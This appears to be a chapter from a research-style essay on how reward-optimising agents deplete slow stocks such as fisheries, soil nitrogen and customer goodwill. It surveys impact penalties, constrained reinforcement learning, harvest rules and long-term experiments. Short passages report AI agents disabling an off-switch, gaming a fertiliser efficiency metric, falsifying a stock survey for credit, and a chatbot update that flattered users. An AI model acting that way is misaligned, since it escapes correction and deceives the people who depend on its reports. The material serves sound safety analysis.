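Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁ to Rₙ, which can be random. For each of them the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could earn under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. Its reward is then

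R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An action that barely changes what the agent could achieve is almost free. Breaking equipment is expensive, because many goals would have used it.

The experiments used five grids with episodes of at most 20 steps. The full method, which also looked nine steps ahead, avoided the side effect in all five grids. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed in two. In the grid where Turner and colleagues varied the number of random auxiliary rewards, five were enough, which suggests that damage to one goal usually damages others.

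The formula takes the absolute difference, so it penalises gains as well as losses. This is deliberate, because disabling an off-switch increases what an agent can achieve, and an agent penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch. However, the same rule heavily penalises restoring a depleted stock. An agent that restocks a lake or replaces old pipes enables many future goals and is penalised for each of them. A fishing agent that rebuilds the stock by waiting is not penalised, because waiting is the baseline.

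The auxiliary values also have their own horizon. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to supply a town with 2 fish every year, earning a reward of 1 each year until the first shortfall. A stock of 50 fish can supply the town for 47 years, and a stock of 40 can supply it for 34. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the drop from 50 to 40 fish lowers the value of this goal by 19%. With monthly steps and γ = 0.99, the same drop lowers the value by about 1%, which may be too small for a neural network to detect. Turner and colleagues used γ = 0.996, which is ample for 20 steps but gives an effective horizon of about eight months if each step is a day. If the agent cannot observe the stock at all, an auxiliary reward based on its observations cannot depend directly on the stock.

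In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Agents earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns. The researchers scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns unrelated to the reward, compared with how those patterns would have evolved if left alone. They used a single auxiliary reward from a network that compressed the screen into one number.

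In the task with cells appearing at random, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. In another task it removed only a quarter of the side effects, and in a third it removed 37% but earned less reward. A plain penalty for every cell that differed from the start reduced side effects more in those last two tasks, but it usually earned no reward in the random task. When the researchers raised λ too far, the agent stopped moving. They tested the agents on their training levels, and the damage in SafeLife appears within an episode, so the results provide little evidence about a loss that takes decades.

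### Rewarding what later tasks will need

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that someone may want to do something else in the same place afterwards. They add a reward for leaving the environment fit for later tasks:

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best policy for task i needs to complete it from state s. D(s) is 1 at the end of the episode and 1 − γ before then. At the last step, the formula gives a terminal value based on a list of possible tasks instead of the next owner's income.

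On its own, this reward leads the agent to interfere. It took the sushi away from the diner, because a later task might need the sushi. The remedy compares the agent with a reference copy that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. The algorithm draws a future task, sends both copies towards its goal, and pays only when the slower one arrives:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

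The agent then gains nothing by saving what would have vanished anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, this removes the incentive to interfere. When events are random, even defining the right comparison is harder.

With the exact version of the method, the agent caused no side effects and did not interfere in any grid where the method could run. A reward for being able to return to the start failed whenever the task required an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin. The exact version ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network approximation handled that puzzle but caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

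The paper also shows that the stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no reason to prevent a delayed loss it has set in motion. In the example, an agent must open a door to leave a house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the future breakage when the agent opens the door. Closing the door afterwards does not reduce the penalty, so the agent leaves it open. An irrigation agent that has drilled too many wells would likewise have no reason to close any. A baseline that runs from the start of the episode avoids this problem, provided the episode began before the damage.

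Whether a future-task reward protects a stock depends on the tasks. Suppose β is 100, the episode is ending, and the only later task that needs fish requires 30 of them. The agent could sell them now for a reward of 30. If the task has probability p, leaving them earns 100p, so the agent leaves them only when p exceeds 30%. Krakovna and colleagues approximated the sum over future tasks with ten sampled tasks. A use of the aquifer that accounts for 1% of future tasks would be missing from about 90% of ten-task samples.

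Choosing β is also difficult. They used the largest β that still let the agent complete its task, but the task of earning money from a fishery is never complete, so that rule cannot set β there.

### What has followed

A common objection is that these methods protect the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a 2026 paper on training networks to preserve care for others, makes this objection to both the future-task reward and attainable utility. It matters for stocks because an agent that will never drink from an aquifer may lose no option when the water turns salty.

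*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead credits the agent with the expected value of the final state to other people. One variant counts only the person who would be worst off. Another caps the credit at the value of the starting state, so the agent is penalized for harm but not rewarded for improvement. In the fishery at a 2% discount rate, raising an inherited stock from 20 to 30 is worth about 10 to the next owner, but the capped variant gives the agent no credit for it. *Be Considerate* also warns that an agent facing a bad final credit may try never to finish. It proves that the agent will finish if there is no discounting, every step is penalized, and some policy always reaches an end.

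Few of these ideas have been tried outside gridworlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes impact measures as hard to apply to advanced agents, which work in open-ended settings that nobody can fully observe. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on language-model agents have mostly tested for harmful actions or put guards between the agent and its tools. One such guard, POLAR, blocks calls that are hard to reverse. This is much better suited to preventing file deletions than slow depletion, because a single refused refund or year of pumping looks harmless. A guard has to keep a running total to detect the depletion.

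### Limits with a learned price

If the developer can name the stock, a limit is more direct. The usual form is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent collects a reward r and a separate cost c at each step:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here d is the budget. The cost might be 1 for each year in which the stock is below a floor. To train such an agent, many algorithms turn the limit into a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and after each round of training the algorithm updates

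λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

where C is the measured cost and α a learning rate. The price rises while the agent exceeds its budget and can fall once it keeps within it.

In the fishery with a 5% discount rate and no harvest costs, the best stock without a limit is zero. A floor of 30 has the same effect as paying the owner 0.03 a year for each fish in the water. At that level, one more fish adds 0.02 to yearly regrowth. Together with the payment, this equals the 5% the owner could earn by selling the fish and investing the money. A developer who knows the growth curve can calculate the payment. Otherwise, the developer can use the multiplier method, which needs data on what happens when the agent breaks the limit.

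Slow stocks often produce no violations during training. The agent that takes 2 fish a year stays above a floor of 30 for about 25 years. A five-year episode records no violation, so λ stays at zero and the limit has no influence on training. Discounting can also make a distant violation negligible. With monthly steps and γ = 0.99, a collapse in year 47 has about 0.3% of the weight of the same collapse today.

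Because the limit applies to an expected total, it can also permit disaster in a minority of runs. Ignoring discounting, a budget of one year below the floor per 20-year run allows one run in twenty to spend all 20 years there. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes budgets that get used up, such as fuel, from limits that apply at every step. A yearly catch quota is a budget, while a minimum stock is a limit at every step.

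Whenever the agent breaks such a limit, Milosevic and colleagues multiply its current reward and the weight of all later rewards by a number below 1. This worked well for a simulated body with 90 muscles, but it could backfire on a stock that is already too low. Suppose the floor is 20, the agent starts with 15 fish, and each year below the floor multiplies current and later rewards by 0.8. At a 2% discount rate, waiting seven years for the stock to recover is then worth about 8, while selling all 15 fish at once is worth 12. The agent would sell them all because the rule has made later rewards count for too little. Milosevic and colleagues do not promise that the agent will never break a limit. Guaranteeing that requires something outside the agent, such as a controller that blocks any catch that would take the stock below the floor.

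Learned penalty weights also tend to oscillate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the basic update to a controller that reacts only to accumulated error. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the weight rises too late, overshoots, and makes the agent overcautious. It proposes an additional penalty that responds immediately. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering and reports less oscillation, so far only in simulation. Developers should therefore check how well the agent stayed within the limit over the last stretch of training, not only at the final checkpoint, which may come at a point in the cycle when the agent happens to comply.

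### Which floors an agent can keep for ever

A stock can be above its floor even when no policy can keep it from eventually falling below. Viability theory addresses this problem with the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure forever.

If the floor is 20 fish and a town must have 1.05 fish every year, a stock of 30 can supply the town indefinitely, because it regrows by exactly 1.05 a year. A stock of 25 regrows by only 0.94, so it shrinks, slowly at first, and reaches the floor after about 29 years. A monitor that checks only whether the stock is above 20 would report no problem in all that time. The alarm should therefore be set at 30, where the kernel starts. That threshold depends on the commitment to the town as well as the stock's biology. If the town could go without fish for a few years, every stock from 20 upwards would be viable.

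Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, under mild conditions, a developer can enforce such a limit just by penalising failure. With any large enough finite penalty, the best policy stays in the kernel and is also the best of all safe policies. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and that a needlessly large one can make learning harder.

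Suppose the fishery has a floor of 20 fish and no town to supply. An owner who keeps 20 fish harvests 0.80 a year, which is worth 16 at a 5% discount rate. Selling all the fish brings in 20, so the penalty for breaking the floor has to exceed 4. With monthly steps and γ = 0.99, the harvests are worth only 6.6, and the penalty has to exceed 13.4. If scoring ends on a certain day, the penalty on that day has to exceed 20, because later harvests don't count. A developer who lowers γ to speed up learning may therefore need to triple the penalty.

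The theorem describes exact optimal policies, which training only approximates. If growth is random, there may also be no stock level that is safe forever. The developer then has to choose an acceptable probability of failure over a stated number of years.

### The nitrogen study

In *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*, Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues at Wageningen University (2025) applied learned limits to a simulated version of a real farming problem. They trained agents to fertilise winter wheat in a crop model calibrated to Lelystad in the Netherlands. Each week the agent applied between 0 and 80 kg of nitrogen per hectare. Each episode covered one growing season, and the tests used the weather of 39 past years.

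Two indicators measured the effect on the soil. Nitrogen use efficiency is the nitrogen in the harvested grain divided by the nitrogen input. It should lie between 0.5 and 0.9, because a higher ratio suggests that the crop is depleting the soil's nitrogen. Nitrogen surplus is the nitrogen input minus the nitrogen in the harvested grain, and the target was 0 to 40 kg per hectare.

One agent's reward included both indicators and added extra for yield only when both were in range. Three others used rewards from earlier research and treated the indicators as limits, enforced by Lagrange multipliers. All four also had limits on the number of applications (four a season) and their timing (between emergence and flowering). The table gives medians.

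| Policy | Yield (t/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | Efficiency | Profit (€/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators in the reward | 9.43 | 27 | 0.87 | 1,440 |
| Reward for extra yield | 9.61 | 50 | 0.79 | 1,460 |
| Reward for yield, less nitrogen lost | 9.05 | −11 | 1.07 | 1,390 |
| Reward for profit | 9.93 | 120 | 0.61 | 1,490 |
| Farmers' fixed schedule | 9.61 | 53 | 0.78 | 1,490 |
| Planner benchmark that knew the weather | 9.73 | 40 | 0.83 | 1,490 |

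In the season that the paper shows in detail, the limits on number and timing held, but the limits on the indicators did not. The profit agent's surplus was three times the maximum. Baja and colleagues found that the network meant to predict violations did so badly for these two indicators, and concluded that such composite measures are hard to constrain directly. There may be a simpler reason, because their formulas, as printed, penalize the agent when the indicators are inside the allowed range. This is probably a misprint, but if the code did the same, the experiment provides little evidence about whether such limits can work.

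The timing limit was there because agents gamed the efficiency measure in early runs. They held back fertiliser until the end of the season, which made their efficiency look good, and then applied it just before harvest.

The agent with the indicators in its reward came closest to the surplus target, but it was not clearly the best for the soil. Its efficiency was above 0.9 in 10 of the 39 years, while the farmers' schedule never exceeded 0.9. The agent's median surplus was 27 kg of nitrogen per hectare, but a median of 43 kg escaped to water and air. If these medians are roughly typical of one season, the field lost about 15 kg per hectare, even with all the straw left on it. The same calculation gives a gain of about 8 kg for the farmers' schedule. The soil was reset after each episode, so no agent had to farm a field in the condition it had left it. A reward on yearly flows is a weak substitute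 for a limit on the stock of soil nitrogen, measured over many seasons.

### How fisheries and water agencies write limits

Fishery managers often fix in advance how the catch will respond to each new estimate of the stock. Such a harvest control rule typically has a target, a trigger below which fishing slows down, and a floor at which it stops. For the example with harvest costs, where the target at 2% is 40, a rule might read:

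- At 35 fish or more, catch 3% of the estimated stock each year.
- Between 35 and 20, reduce the percentage in a straight line from 3% to zero.
- Below 20, catch nothing.

A 3% catch equals regrowth when the stock is 40 fish, so the stock drifts towards 40 from above or below. At 30 fish, the rule allows a 2% catch, or 0.6 fish, while 1.05 grow back.

The sloping part also limits the damage from bad estimates. If the survey always overcounts by 10 fish, this rule lets the stock fall to about 23, which is far below the target but still above the floor. Taking a flat 3% of the same inflated count would eventually leave no fish.

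The Pacific halibut fishery uses a rule of this type. The International Pacific Halibut Commission reduces fishing when the spawning stock falls below 30% of its unfished level and stops it at 20%, though its members still negotiate the final catch. In the Gulf of Alaska, a marine heatwave from 2014 to 2016 killed much of the cod. Managers cut the catch limit by about 80% for 2018, and when the estimated spawning stock fell below 20% of its unfished level, they closed the federal cod fishery for 2020. The rule worked as intended, but it could not prevent a decline that began with the heatwave.

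A rule doesn't help much if the estimate it uses stays high while the stock collapses, as happened with Newfoundland's northern cod. In the 1980s, scientists relied partly on the catch rates of commercial trawlers, which stayed high because the boats kept finding the remaining schools. Canada closed the fishery in 1992 and did not declare an end to the moratorium until 2024.

Under California's 2014 groundwater law, local agencies set their own targets and limits. For each monitoring well, an agency sets a measurable objective, the level it aims for, and a minimum threshold, below which it expects significant and unreasonable harm. The agency also decides how many wells must fall below their thresholds, and for how long, before the breach counts. Agencies have 20 years to bring their basins into balance.

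Many of the plans set thresholds well below the water levels of 2015. The Water Foundation estimated in 2020 that if water in the San Joaquin Valley fell to the thresholds, between 4,000 and 12,000 household wells would go partly or completely dry. In 2023 the state rejected the plans for six basins, and in 2024 it placed two of those basins, Tulare Lake and Tule, on probation. It is too early to know whether water levels will stay above the thresholds, since the deadlines fall in the early 2040s.

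An agent will treat a generous threshold as permission to go right up to it. With a 5% discount rate and no harvest costs, a fishing agent with 50 fish and a floor of 20 will sell 30 on the first day and then keep the stock at 20. Similarly, the planner benchmark in the nitrogen study had a median surplus of 39.9 kg in every soil scenario, just under the limit of 40. A developer should therefore set the floor at a level where the stock could safely stay indefinitely, plus a margin for measurement error.

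### Penalty, floor or price

In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman compared prices with quantity limits for a regulator who does not know what compliance will cost. A limit is better when a small excess does great harm, and a price is better when harm grows gradually but the cost of compliance could rise steeply. For a stock with a tipping point, such as a fish population that dies out below a minimum size, this favours a floor on the stock's size. If nobody knows where the tipping point is, the floor needs a wider safety margin, and a price cannot replace it.

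A fee can work better than a quota when the regulator is unsure how large the stock is. In 2002 Weitzman showed this for fisheries where the regulator has to act before knowing how many fish there are. In the example with a harvest cost of 10/x, a fee of 0.75 per fish makes fishing unprofitable when there are fewer than 40 fish, because at 40 the fee and the cost of catching a fish add up to its price of 1. If the regulator believes there are 45 fish and sets a quota of 5, but there are really 35, the quota takes the stock down to 30. With the fee, nobody fishes until the stock is back above 40.

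The fee works only because fish cost more to catch when they are scarce. With customer goodwill, a flat fee would lead the agent to use up either all of the stock or none of it, as a flat credit for leftover fish does. To avoid this, the fee would have to rise as the stock fell, which again requires an estimate of the stock.

An agent that can falsify the estimate can defeat either method, but its maximum gain depends on the method. With a floor of 20, false readings let it sell at most 20 more real fish. If the agent earns a credit of 1.2 for every fish the survey shows, it gains by making the survey show as many nonexistent fish as possible, with a maximum credit of 120 when the sea appears full. Capping the credit at a target of 30 fish reduces that maximum to 36. A quota on the catch depends less on the survey from day to day, because someone can count the landings.

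General penalties on side effects are better suited to stocks that the developer has not thought of. They offer some protection against abrupt damage, but to prevent slow depletion the developer has to choose their baseline and horizon as carefully as a direct limit. Once the developer has identified a stock, it is safer to enforce a minimum level outside the agent and use a price to guide use above that level. In the fishery, that could mean the fee of 0.75, a ban on fishing when the stock is below 20, and an independent survey.

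## Estimating goodwill and other stocks that nobody measures directly

Fees, floors and quotas all depend on knowing roughly how much of a stock is left. Nobody can count customer goodwill the way biologists survey fish, and customers may not leave until months after an agent refuses them a refund. Goodwill is still the hidden stock with the best evidence, because online companies can treat large random groups of users differently for a year or more and compare how the groups behave.

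### Goodwill as a stock that fades

In 1962 the economists Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow proposed an equation that many later models of goodwill build on:

dG/dt = u − kG

G is the stock of goodwill, u is the company's yearly spending on building it, and k is the rate at which it fades as customers forget. Nerlove and Arrow used u for advertising, but it can also stand for refunds and good service, and it can be negative when an agent annoys people.

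If a unit of goodwill costs 1 to build, the company should keep building until one more unit adds only δ + k to yearly profit, where δ is the discount rate and k is the rate at which goodwill fades. The rule for fish was F′(x) = δ, but the return on goodwill must also cover k because goodwill fades unless someone renews it. If half of it fades in three months, k is about 2.8 a year. Raising the discount rate from 2% to 5% moved the fish target from 30 to zero, but it raises the required return on goodwill by only about 1%. For a stock that fades this quickly, a slightly wrong discount rate does much less damage than a test that ends too soon.

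Suppose an app starts sending each user one more notification a week. Each notification brings one extra visit, but it also lowers goodwill by an amount worth 0.1 visits a week, and that loss fades with a half-life of 13 weeks. After t weeks, the change in weekly visits is

1 − 0.1 × (1 − e^(−kt))/k

where k is now 0.053 a week. Visits are up by 0.81 a week after two weeks, back to where they started after 14 weeks, and down by 0.76 after a year. A two-week test would recommend the extra notification.

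Under the equation, rebuilding goodwill costs a company the same however little is left. This is too optimistic, because a customer who has deleted the app will not see the company's apology.

### Long experiments on real users

Google's advertising team wanted to know whether poor ads teach people to ignore ads. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain why running a test for longer did not answer this. The immediate effect of a change in ads is large and varies with the season, which hides the small change in users' habits. They therefore showed both groups the same ads after the test, so any remaining difference had to come from the ads users had seen during the test.

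That method gives no result until the end, so they added another group. Each day they picked a fresh set of users who normally saw the standard page and showed them the new ads for that day only. This group and the long-term group see the same ads on the same day and differ only in what they saw before. Comparing them comes close to measuring goodwill directly, and the continuation test for agents uses the same idea.

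Across ten changes to the ads, people's readiness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves, as the goodwill equation predicts. On smartphones the effect was strong enough that Google cut the number of ads by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and his co-authors report that this benefited both users and the business. Stourm and Bax (2017), in *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions*, add that the cut substantially reduced revenue at first, while click-through rates rose by up to 4% within ten weeks. Each of Google's long studies took about three months, so even Google had few to learn from.

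A three-month experiment would have been too short at the internet radio service Pandora. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed almost 35 million Pandora listeners for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1% of all listeners, got different combinations of ad breaks per hour (three, four or six) and ads per break (one, two, or alternating between one and two). Another 10% of listeners kept the usual schedule. Pandora could not fill every slot, and the experiment covered only its mobile app, so the heaviest group heard 5.0 ads an hour and the lightest 2.7.

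Each extra ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by 2.1%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, and a test lasting a month or two could have detected only a third of it. Shorter listening on the days when people used the service accounted for 18% of the loss. The rest came from people who used it on fewer days or stopped altogether, so a score based on listening time per day of use would have missed most of the loss.

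Using up this goodwill may still have been profitable for Pandora. The group with the heaviest ad load heard 38% more ads per hour than the control group and was listening 2.9% less by the end, so Pandora played it roughly a third more ads. More listeners also bought the ad-free subscription. Whether Pandora gained overall depends on what advertisers pay, and Goli and colleagues had agreed with Pandora not to discuss what the company should do.

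*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. Listening again took over a year to stabilise, but subscriptions took less than six months. A developer who watched only subscriptions would have thought the effect was complete while listening was still falling.

Pandora's early result had the right sign but was too small. In other cases the early result had the wrong sign. In a year-long experiment, Facebook sent some users only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. Their usage fell at first and then slowly rose again (*Analytics at Meta*, 2023). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar cases. In the first, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its post-ranking formula for a random group of users.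 The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and ad-heavy pages. In the second, YouTube did the opposite and ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends few notifications | Usage down | Usage up after a year |
| Facebook drops quality terms | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity down after two years |
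| YouTube ranks tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

An agent that Facebook had scored on one month of activity would have learned to remove the quality terms.

### Surrogates and the surrogate index

Most developers cannot wait two years for each decision, so they use a surrogate, a short-run measurement that predicts the long-run outcome. Doctors do the same when they judge a cancer drug by the size of the tumour instead of waiting to count deaths. One surrogate rarely captures everything, and the surrogate index therefore combines several into a single prediction:

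μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the long-run outcome, such as visits over the next year. S is a set of early measurements, and X describes the users before the experiment. The developer first fits μ to old records in which Y is known, then runs a short experiment to measure S in two new groups. The difference between the groups' average predicted Y is the estimated long-run effect.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues tried this on a job-training experiment in California in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard errors were also 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine years, because the index leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the training.

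*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method. The experiment must assign people to groups at random, or as good as randomly after accounting for X. The treatment must affect Y only through S (surrogacy). The relation between early and late results must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment (comparability).

The extra notification breaks the last two. In old records, people who visit an app often also tend to stay with it, because they like it. An index fitted to those records therefore predicts that people will stay longer the more they visit. The notification raises visits but lowers liking, so the index predicts a gain when there will be a loss. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) traces it to hidden causes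 shared by early and late outcomes, which can make a surrogate overstate the long-run effect even when the treatment works entirely through S.

More data of the same kind does not fix this. Goli and colleagues tried to recover Pandora's result from the ordinary records of 18 million listeners in the control group. Depending on the method, an extra ad per hour appeared to reduce listening by 3.5% to 11.5%, when the true figure was about 2%. Adding statistical controls made the estimate worse. One likely reason is that Pandora limits how often anyone hears the same ad. People who listen for many hours run out of ads and so hear fewer per hour, which makes it look in the records as if hearing fewer ads caused them to listen longer.

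Instagram avoided a mistake of this sort by changing what its notification model estimated. The earlier model sent notifications that people were likely to click. The new model estimated how much each notification would change what a person did, since many people would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications with no fall in engagement.

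### How often the short run misleads

Surrogates have worked well in routine use. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of data to predict 63-day results for 1,098 variants in 200 tests of Netflix's recommendation algorithms. The predictions matched the actual results on whether a variant had a significant effect about 95% of the time. Of the variants that would have been launched based on the predictions, 79% also passed at 63 days. These made up 65% of all the variants that passed at 63 days. None of the variants chosen this way turned out to be significantly harmful.

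The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The surrogate predicted no effect in 86.5% of cases, and if both percentages are correct, agreement can't have exceeded 92.5%. The 63-day outcome is also an average that includes the 14 days the surrogate used, and 63 days is early compared with Pandora's timescale.

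*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that effects seldom change sign between the short and the long run. They thought that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals are more interesting to read about. In 2012, Microsoft researchers could not find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. A developer should therefore not assume that every short-run gain leads to a long-run loss.

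The experts named three exceptions, all involving things that an agent earning money from customers controls. The effects of changing signals of content quality can reverse, as at Facebook and YouTube. The effects of heavy monetisation in games can also reverse, because it raises revenue until players leave. The third exception is pricing on sites such as Airbnb, where guests book the same night anywhere from days to months ahead, so a short test captures only some of those bookings.

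A short test that gets the sign of an effect right may still get its size wrong. Participants estimated that half of a ranking change's final effect on daily users of social media appears within about a month. If the effect follows the goodwill equation, a one-week test would show only about 15% of the final effect.

Sigerson and colleagues favour simple surrogates. They argue that the short-run value of the metric that matters in the long run is often hard to beat, though it does poorly for rare events such as travel bookings, for radically new products, and for revenue when raising it lowers engagement. They also prefer surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary records, although few companies have run enough long experiments for that. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

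Selection bias limits what anyone can infer from existing experiments. Teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large, and they are especially quick to stop one that looks bad, so few long tests have large effects or poor early results. When Facebook cut notifications, usage fell at first, and most companies would have ended the test before usage recovered. Short tests also over-represent very active users and miss anyone who does not visit during the test. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce, so the "seldom" claim is based largely on the experience of people who work at the platforms.

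### When an agent optimises the surrogate

The more serious limit for someone building an agent is that people proposed most of the changes in these experiments and usually had a reason to think each would improve the product. An agent may instead try thousands of changes and keep whichever score highest.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes, of which 20 deplete goodwill. The short-run effects of the other 980 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The depleting changes have the same standard deviation but a mean of 3, because using up goodwill improves short-run results. If the agent keeps the 20 changes with the highest short-run scores, about 14 of them will be depleting changes, which is 70% of the selection compared with 2% of the candidates.

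*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies this problem in general form. It treats the gap between a proxy and the real goal as a random quantity and examines what happens to the goal as ever higher values of the proxy are selected. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the results, selection keeps helping if the goal has a heavier tail than the gap, meaning that it produces more extreme values. As the gap's tail grows heavier, selection stops helping and eventually does harm. A few tricks that raise the score enormously without serving the goal are enough to give the gap a heavy tail.

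People can find such tricks too. One workshop participant described a team that knows engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, the 7-day figure rises and stops predicting the 60-day figure.

Systems that learn how many ads to show use surrogates that cover very different lengths of time. *Ad-load Balancing via Off-policy Learning in a Content Marketplace* (Sagtani, Jhawar and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained for the Indian social network ShareChat. It measures satisfaction as a weighted sum of signals from each visit, with the weights chosen so that the sum correlates as strongly as possible with whether the user returns the next day. Playing a video counts +0.62 and leaving the app right after an ad counts −1.23. In live tests the system improved both satisfaction and ad revenue. But next-day return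 is itself only a surrogate, and it may miss slower effects, since at Pandora the effect of ads kept growing for a year.

*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports a 66-day experiment on an Android app store. Showing six ads per search instead of one raised revenue by 43% but cut app installs by up to 5% and daily engagement by up to 2.2%. Among users who saw four or more ads, engagement was still trending downwards. The researchers then built an algorithm that picks the number of ads for each search term from recent revenue and installs. Over 22 days it earned as much as a fixed policy of five ads and produced about 3% more installs.

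That score has no term for the gradual loss of goodwill. If months of heavy advertising tire users out, installs fall no matter how many ads the algorithm shows next, and nothing in the score links the drop to the earlier ads. But the design keeps 10% of users permanently on fixed numbers of ads, so comparing those groups after a year would show how much goodwill each policy had used up.

Other methods try to include long-term outcomes in the score. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index for 18-month revenue to decide which newspaper subscribers should get discounts. A policy trained on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing one. The index-based policy did about as well as one trained on the true 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues point out that this comparison had little statistical power. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes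 a recommender that treats early signs as imperfect evidence about the long-term reward, whereas an earlier method assumed they were perfect surrogates.

Chatbot developers face the same choice when they change a model or its instructions. Chai Research, a chatbot company, reported in 2023 that filtering replies with a model trained on engagement signals lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had looked good in small user tests. Retention is a better target than ratings because it takes longer to fake, but people also return to products they wish they used less.

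A platform with a good estimate of lost goodwill can charge advertisers for it. Stourm and Bax analyse an auction that subtracts from each advertiser's bid the future revenue that its ad will cost the platform. In their example with ten advertisers, an ordinary auction brings in 5.57 but shows an ad that costs 2.20 in later revenue, which leaves 3.37. With the charge, a less annoying ad wins and the platform keeps 3.84. They assume that the platform knows each ad's cost, which in practice it can learn only from experiments like those at Google and Pandora.

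### Water, soil and early warnings

Physical stocks rarely have millions of comparable users. An aquifer has a limited number of wells, and the water level in a well is only an indirect measure of how much water is left. Where water drains out of the pores as the level falls, a one-metre drop can mean a loss of 0.1 to 0.3 cubic metres under each square metre of land. In a confined aquifer, where the water is under pressure, the same drop often means a loss of a thousandth of a cubic metre or less. A reading taken beside a running pump also understates the level in the aquifer as a whole.

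Soil carbon changes slowly and varies from one spot to the next. Suppose a field holds 50 tonnes per hectare and loses 0.2 tonnes a year, and each survey has a standard error of 1 tonne. The difference between two surveys then has a standard error of 1.4 tonnes, and the loss takes 14 years to reach twice that standard error. Taking four times as many samples in each survey would cut this to 7 years, which is still longer than a five-year lease.

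Between surveys, a developer can update the estimate with a growth equation, then correct it when a new reading arrives. Suppose the equation puts the fish stock at 46 with a standard error of 6, and a survey then finds 36 with a standard error of 8. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared standard error gives 42.4, with a standard error of 4.8. For decisions about a floor, it is safer to use the low end of the range, two standard errors below the estimate, which is about 33. The harvest rule that starts to reduce the catch at 35 would then call for slightly less fishing. The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent and that neither source is biased. If the growth rate in the equation is too high, the estimate will be too high every year.

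Some ecologists hope to detect trouble without measuring the stock's safe limit. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks, so its fluctuations should grow and each reading should resemble the last more closely. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested this by gradually adding predatory bass to a lake, starting in 2008, and published their results in 2011. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Laboratory populations of yeast have shown similar signs before collapsing.

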